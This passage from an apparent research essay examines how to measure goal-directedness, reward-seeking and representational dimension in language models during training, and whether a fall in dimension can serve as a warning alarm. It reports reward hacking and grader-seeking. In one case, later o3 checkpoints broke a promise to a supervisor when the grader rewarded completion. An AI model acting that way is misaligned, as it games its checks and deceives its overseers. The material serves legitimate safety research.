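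The result changes if the researcher measures goals over actions instead of outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, because one can always invent a preference for doing exactly what the system does. The mouse that always goes left would then score 0.69. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness over the text it writes. Mode collapse makes a model's text more deterministic, so it would raise this score even if the model's goals had not changed.

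The paper's experiments used a small grid with a cliff. Policies that took more random actions scored lower. Enlarging the target region also lowered the score for the intended goal, even though the policies were still optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The measure requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation for large systems.

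*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds problems with looking for goals inside a model, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The definition's dependence on the choice of variables is a weakness. Still, a developer who chooses the outcomes before training can compare checkpoints on them, even if another choice would have given different scores.

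### Ability and effort

A capable model reaches more outcomes than a weak one, so success alone is a poor measure of goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}} ,$$

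where $R$ is average performance. Suppose that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm and it actually builds 17 cm, its score is 0.67. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills allow.

To estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities, the team tested each skill separately. In the tower task, a model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The team recorded how accurately the model estimated a single block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements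 when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only somewhat. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The experiment suggests another way that a model can have a goal and still vary its actions. A model that measures until it can tell the blocks apart will take more measurements when their heights are close, so its sequences will vary more from trial to trial than those of a model that always measures each block once. The second model will probably build shorter towers. However, Everitt and colleagues note that language models sometimes get stuck in a loop when a task requires the same output many times, so a high number of measurements may reflect looping rather than effort.

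Another of their tasks replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia, so a fixed sequence of moves would usually fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests what the agent can do, then makes the same kind of controlled changes to the environment. It also checks whether the agent's activations contain information about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. If a model can describe the alternative route but doesn't take it, the failure isn't due to a lack of knowledge.

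All of these tests concern goals that the researcher gave the model or proposed in advance. A high score on the tower task shows that a model applies itself to a request, which developers want, but it doesn't show that training has given the model a goal of its own.

### Coherent preferences and incoherent errors

One could also look for goals in a model's stated choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a single scale of value to each model's answers. The scale fitted the choices of more capable models better. This is some evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences, but a model may state a preference without acting on it. Coherent preferences also don't imply that the model's other behavior varies less, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still need a different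 plan to bring about each one.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies coherence through errors. If we ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, it may keep choosing the same wrong answer, or it may choose inconsistently. The paper calls the systematic part bias and the inconsistent part variance, and defines

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}} .$$

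If a system consistently pursued the wrong objective, its errors would be mostly bias. The paper's title refers to a 2023 theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe with a single goal. In an artificial environment, variance did become the larger part of the error as models grew.

A higher error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at pursuing a goal, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose training lowers the squared bias from 0.40 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%, but total error falls by 90%, so the new model hits its target much more consistently.

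A model that has collapsed onto one wrong answer makes errors with high bias and almost no variance, as does a model that consistently pursues the wrong objective. Low variance in errors is therefore only weak evidence that a model has a goal, and low variety in answers is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Testing for reward-seeking

Research on reward-seeking provides the most direct evidence that training can create something like a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's answers in training or in a test.

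Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing agent hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a coding test only because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking but behaves as intended.

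A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. When they do, no measure of their outputs, including effective dimensionality, can distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's, these preferences were reversed.

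The documents had to describe the grader and users as wanting opposite things. In early experiments, they described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the others would want the same thing. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law.

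The team tested the method on three models it had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Their choices between other parties changed much less, which makes it less likely that they had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear in short programming tasks, but results were mixed in some longer ones.

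The effect was largest in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Share of variance explained by the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 3% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 61% |

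The last column can be calculated from the two rates if both copies make the same number of attempts. For the late checkpoint, the average rate is 48%, so the variance of a single choice is $0.48 \times 0.52 = 0.25$. The 0.78 difference in rate between the two beliefs contributes $(0.78/2)^2 = 0.152$ of that variance.

In this test, reward-seeking appears as greater variation. If a researcher varied the belief given to the copies, the late checkpoint's behavior would vary more between conditions than the early one's, so a fall in dimension would point to the wrong checkpoint. Giving every copy the same belief would hide this effect, and the behavior might look very uniform.

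Reward-seeking can also add distinctions inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. Such a new distinction could raise the dimension of activations, or it could be too small to affect it.

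The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may be too small, or its reinforcement learning too limited, for reward-seeking to develop. The difference could also come from how well the documents changed each model's beliefs.

### Varied training and general strategies

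To explain why reward-seeking might spread, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the others, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. If $T$ is the share of answers with the trait, then

$$T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}} = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) .$$

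Suppose 10% of answers mention the grader. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.45 and the probability of the others by 0.95, the covariance is $0.145 - 0.1 = 0.045$, and the share rises to 14.5%. The equation holds whether or not mentioning the grader helped earn the reward, so a trait can spread merely because it tends to accompany good answers.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would win. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward, with probability $p$, or relies on a skill specific to that task. If these approaches earn average rewards of $r_g$ and $r_l$, the expected reward is

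$$R = p\, r_g + (1-p)\, r_l ,$$

and training changes the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)(r_g - r_l) .$$

When reward-seeking is rare, it spreads very slowly, even if it earns more reward than the specific skills. This gives those skills time to improve, and if they come to earn as much, reward-seeking stops spreading. More varied training can change the result if reasoning about the reward carries over between environments, because every environment then reinforces it, while the specific skills have to improve separately. In the toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at first.

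*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is closer to the toy model and argues that a single goal could have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. But many harmless abilities, such as arithmetic, also work across environments, so a strategy's generality doesn't make it a goal.

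If varied training does favor general strategies, the argument from dimension has another problem, because a model can adopt a more general strategy without its actions becoming less varied. Suppose a model trains in fifty environments, each with a different grader. It could learn fifty separate habits, or it could learn one rule, which is to work out what the grader checks and do that. If both approaches earn full reward, the model may produce the same fifty kinds of answers either way. If the graders' standards then changed, a model with the single rule would change its answers, while a model with fifty habits would not.

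Any narrowing would be more likely to appear in the model's reasoning, which might consider in every environment what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, on tests designed to reveal it. Measuring the variety of reasoning and of final answers separately could help detect a shared strategy. Researchers would still need to read the repeated passages, since the repetition might equally come from the model restating the question at the start of every answer.

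### Measuring dimension and goals together

No published study appears to have measured both effective dimensionality and goal-directedness on the same checkpoints. Two separate studies of Olmo 3 come closest. Karouzos and colleagues found that its answers lost much of their variety, and vigji found no rise in reward-seeking. But most of the loss in the reasoning version happened during SFT, and vigji tested the effect of RLVR, so the results don't rule out a goal that was already present after SFT.

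A better experiment would start from a single checkpoint and train two groups of models, with several random seeds in each, on computer tasks with a clear final state, such as getting files into a particular folder. One group would practice from varied starting states, with tools that sometimes fail, so that its models have to find other routes. The other group would learn only the usual route. Both would train until they succeeded equally often when nothing went wrong.

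At every checkpoint, the researcher would measure the dimension of the actions, the total variance and dimension of the final states, and the dimension of activations on a fixed set of texts. Half of the tests would block the usual route. To separate goals from ability, the researcher would also tell each model to use the alternative route and record how often it could. Suppose two models can each follow the alternative 90% of the time when told to, but on their own one finds it 9% of the time and the other 81%. The first uses a tenth of its ability to recover, and the second uses nine tenths.

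The contrastive documents from Højmark and colleagues would provide a separate test for goals that the researcher hadn't trained deliberately. Applying them to every checkpoint would show whether the dimension changes before, during or after a rise in reward-seeking.

A fall in dimension would be better evidence that a model has goals if lower dimension predicted better recovery from blocked routes, after accounting for ability and for success when routes are open. The grid example suggests the opposite for the dimension of actions, because the models that recover try more varied actions, while the habitual ones repeat the route that no longer works. If the two groups had the same activation dimension, a developer couldn't use a fall in that measure to tell whether a model had learned a goal or a habit.

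## Testing dimension as an alarm during training

Effective dimensionality could be useful as an alarm even if it can't identify the cause of a problem. It would have to fall before the model's behavior gets worse and stay steady in most runs where nothing goes wrong. A developer needs many training runs, including ones without problems, to test this.

### Designing the test

The developer first has to decide what event the alarm should predict. The safest definition uses a fixed threshold, such as a drop of five percentage points in pass@256 from the starting model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) twice defined an event as the moment when a run reached half of its own highest score, and both times a single outlying score distorted the result.

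The developer should also choose the texts, layer, estimator and threshold before looking at any results. Five estimators, four layers and three thresholds give 60 possible alarms, and the best one will probably perform well on a handful of runs by chance.

The behavioral tests used to judge whether a run went wrong must not use the dimension, and they need enough questions to give a reliable result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

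Some of the healthy runs should also lose dimensions, since otherwise almost any threshold will seem to work. Grokking networks are a good example because their dimension falls as they learn arithmetic. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the eigenspectrum as a fraction of its maximum. It fell below about 0.61 in all ten random seeds, on average 1,020 steps before the networks could solve new problems. In a layer with 128 axes, that threshold would be an effective rank of about 19.

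An engineer who treated this fall in entropy as a fault and corrected it would have slowed the learning. When the team altered the activations to prevent the fall, the networks took about 5,000 steps longer to learn. But entropy also fell in networks of a simpler design that never learned to solve new problems, so the fall didn't guarantee a good outcome.

The size of the fall in dimension may not help much in detecting a new capability. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tracked a rescaled participation ratio for the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in one network. The ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.71 within the first 500 passes through the data, as the network began to solve new problems. It had reached 0.13 by pass 20,000, so most of the fall came long after the improvement began.

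Howe's experiment is a good model for the rest of the design, although Howe predicted a new skill rather than a fault. The skill is induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" in a text predicts B when it next sees A. A simpler component that attends to the previous token forms first, and Howe used its strength as the alarm. Thirty small language models that differed only in their random seeds learned induction. Another fifteen could not, because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer.

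The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, about 85% of the way through the learning time. It never went off in the fifteen other runs. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs by learning time equally well (the correlation was 0.977 for both), but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps. The two alarms would look equally useful if judged only by correlation.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. It predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, which was correct in ten of ten runs with a wider model and nine of ten with a new artificial language. However, halving the learning rate more than doubled this delay. The ratio of the alarm step to the step at which the skill appeared was more consistent. It was typically 84% across 80 runs, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict the skill at about step 5,950.

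Howe also looked for conditions that would make the alarm fail. In a language where looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason, all ten runs that couldn't learn induction triggered it falsely. Requiring a small improvement in copying repeated text at the same checkpoint eliminated these false alarms.

Another of Howe's results is a direct reason for caution about measures like effective dimensionality. A spectral signal that needed no labels at first gave 34,200 steps of warning before small networks learned to solve new problems, but it gave false alarms in a confirmation test on new runs. It had mostly detected a change Howe made to the training rather than the coming improvement.

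### When most alarms are false

Faults are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate alarm is hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 checkpoints are faulty, and the alarm goes off for 80% of the faulty checkpoints and 20% of the others. It then gives 40 true alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of the alarms are real. If the alarm does not go off, the chance of a fault falls from 5% to 1.3%, because only 10 of the remaining 770 checkpoints are faulty.

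The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} .$$

The odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and the alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second test with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 19. The table shows how much this result depends on the tests' mistakes being independent.

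| Evidence of a fault | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Also an independent test with the same accuracy | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Also a similar measure that repeats 90% of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones | 36 | 152 | 19% |
| Also an independent behavioral test that detects 90% of faults and has 10% false alarms | 36 | 19 | 65% |

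Participation ratio and effective rank from the same activations would probably make a poor pair, because a change in batch size or text length could lower both. A behavioral test is more likely to make different mistakes from a dimension measure. However, when both tests must agree, the pair in the second row misses 18 of the 50 faults. A developer could instead use dimension to decide which checkpoints to test thoroughly, which would reduce the number tested from 1,000 to 230 but miss ten faults.

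False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a healthy run with 50 checkpoints would have a 39% chance of at least one. Errors at neighboring checkpoints usually aren't independent, so the developer should count false alarms per run and use each run either to set the threshold or to test it, but not both.

A few dozen healthy runs without a false alarm can still leave open a high false-alarm rate. Howe's final rule gave no false alarms in 33 runs that couldn't learn the skill. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing none in 33 runs is $(1-f)^{33}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 8.7%. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, an alarm with that rate that caught all 50 would also go off in about 83 healthy runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 healthy runs without a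 false alarm.

Hardly anyone can train that many large models. Howe notes that the leading laboratories typically have a single run of each kind, with no comparison run in which the capability can't develop. These laboratories would have to validate an alarm on small models and then assume it works on large ones.

### Feature rank in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers had already tried to use dimension as a sign of failure in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn tasks such as video games from rewards. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Such a network usually learns from targets of the form

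$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a') ,$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier version of the same network. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

Kumar and colleagues counted how many of the largest singular values in the layer before the output were needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. After an initial learning period, this count dropped steeply. In Atari games it often ended between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, and the agents usually played worse as it dropped. The drop did not occur when the network learned from the rewards that actually followed each action. Adding a penalty on the singular values to counteract the drop improved the play of agents learning from recorded games.

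These results suggested that rank could help in choosing between agents without running them. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea across a much wider range of training settings in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. Agents with a higher rank played better within a narrow range of settings, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed across the wider range. Some agents with a collapsed rank played as well as the best from the narrow range.

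Low rank had more than one cause. Agents trained with a very low learning rate had low rank because they had learned only simple behavior. In agents trained with a very high learning rate, rank rose and then collapsed as many of the network's units stopped responding to any input. Rank also dropped to a very small value within a few updates at the start of training, but this early collapse did no harm.

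Both rank and its correlation with performance also depended on the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Rank and performance were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but not in those with tanh units, which respond smoothly to all inputs. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average, so an alarm threshold set on one kind of network would not have worked for the other.

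In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used for RLHF. The rank of the network that chooses actions declined in five of six Atari games, but performance collapsed in only three. So a fall in rank would have been a false alarm in at least two games.

The connection held mainly near collapse, at ranks below about ten. Above that, agents with a lower rank sometimes played better. Sharing most layers between the network that chooses actions and the one that estimates future rewards lowered the highest ranks, but agents in two games with frequent rewards collapsed less often. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the same change made the rank collapse and ruined performance.

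Limiting how much each update could change the inputs to the last hidden layer's units raised the rank and prevented the collapses in two games. This is some evidence that the condition of the network's features matters, but the intervention also kept more units active, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

All three studies compared rank with performance, which is a weaker test than trying a fixed alarm on new runs. Their history gives researchers a reason to vary the training settings before trusting a correlation between dimension and faults in language models.

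### Cheaper signals and what they miss

A developer running reinforcement learning on a language model usually has other signals that take less computation than dimension, because the training program already computes token probabilities and rewards. Measuring dimension doesn't take much either. Truong and colleagues report that computing the spectral entropy adds less than 1% to the time of a training step in a standard setup. It matters more whether dimension provides any information that the other signals don't.

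Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Moalla and colleagues found a failure that this measure would not detect. After the collapse, the agents chose actions almost at random, so entropy was high, but with the same probabilities in every situation. The low rank showed that the network no longer distinguished between situations.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a similar failure in language model agents. They use the identity

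$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X) ,$$

where $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the model's reasoning. The last term is the variety of reasoning for a single input, and $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

Suppose a model has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each of four prompts, and all sixteen lines are different. If it then starts using the same four lines for every prompt, $H(Z \mid X)$ stays at $\ln 4$, but $I(X;Z)$ falls from $\ln 4$ to zero. If different lines have nothing in common, the Vendi Score within each prompt also stays at 4, while the score for the answers pooled across prompts falls from 16 to 4. A pooled measure of dimension could therefore detect a failure that token entropy misses.

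Wang and colleagues detect when a model's reasoning no longer depends on the prompt, without measuring dimension. They compute how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then check whether the prompt that produced it scores highest. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the right prompt scores highest only as often as chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. A related score had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Dimension would have to improve on this score to be worth adding.

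The spread of rewards is even simpler to monitor. If a model succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a problem and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of its reward is

$$p(1-p) .$$

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at either 1% or 99%. Low variance can therefore mean that the model almost always solves a problem or almost never does, and in both cases it can learn little from the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that when variance is low, the parts of the objective that treat all prompts alike, such as the KL penalty, dominate training and make the reasoning less specific. Training only on the prompts with the highest variance improved performance.

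KL divergence from the starting model is another candidate. In *RL's Razor* (2025), forward KL was the best predictor of how much a model forgot while learning a new task. Its predictive score was 0.96, compared with 0.55 for the size of the change in activations and 0.58 for the largest singular value of the weight change. The rank of the weight change couldn't predict forgetting, because it was at its maximum for every training method.

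That result may not be general. Across several models, methods and data sets, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the same divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks. The divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and the new one always gives A, the reverse KL divergence is $\ln 2$ whether A is right or wrong.

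Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose another spectral warning, based on heat capacity, which in physics can rise sharply when a material changes state. They studied it in four settings where networks change abruptly. According to Howe, they do not report its lead time, its false-alarm rate or a comparison with simpler signals, so it isn't yet known whether it would be a better alarm than dimension.

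To find out whether dimension adds information, a developer could fit two models on the same runs. One would predict faults from entropy, reward spread, divergence and accuracy, and the other would also use dimension. The developer would then set both to detect 80% of faults and compare their false-alarm rates on new runs. If adding dimension reduced the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%, for example, the share of alarms that were real in the earlier calculation would rise from 17% to 30%.

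How much dimension adds to other signals seems to depend on which dimension the developer measures. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold, so a measure of output variety can detect a change that accuracy misses. The case for activation dimension is weaker, because it barely improved a prediction of the loss for the small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained. For post-training, no study seems to have compared dimension with all the signals that take less compute to measure.

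### From a fall to a conclusion

Until someone validates an alarm for a particular kind of training, a fall in dimension is best used as a reason to run more tests. The table starts with the tests that need the least work. The last three are worth running at important checkpoints even if the dimension hasn't fallen, because a model can lose abilities, become harmful or acquire a goal without its dimension falling.

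| Next test after a fall | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fall remain with the same texts, sample size and format, and without extreme activations? | The model's activations or outputs have changed. | The fall came from the measurement. |
| Did healthy runs of the same recipe fall as much at this stage? | The fall is normal and isn't evidence of a fault. | The fall is unusual. Check the training settings and continue. |
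| Are correct answers to the same prompt more alike than before? | The model has undergone mode collapse on these prompts. | Fewer errors, or changes between prompts, may explain the fall. |
| With instructions, examples or many samples, does the model do as well as the earlier checkpoint? | Only its defaults have changed on the tasks tested. | It has probably lost some ability, at least in practice. |
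| Does it give more harmful answers than a model with equally narrow but harmless training? | It has become misaligned, whatever its dimension. | These questions did not reveal misalignment. |
| If its usual route is blocked in a new way, does it find another route to the same outcome? | This is evidence that it pursues that outcome. | It may be following a habit, or it may lack the ability to find another route. |
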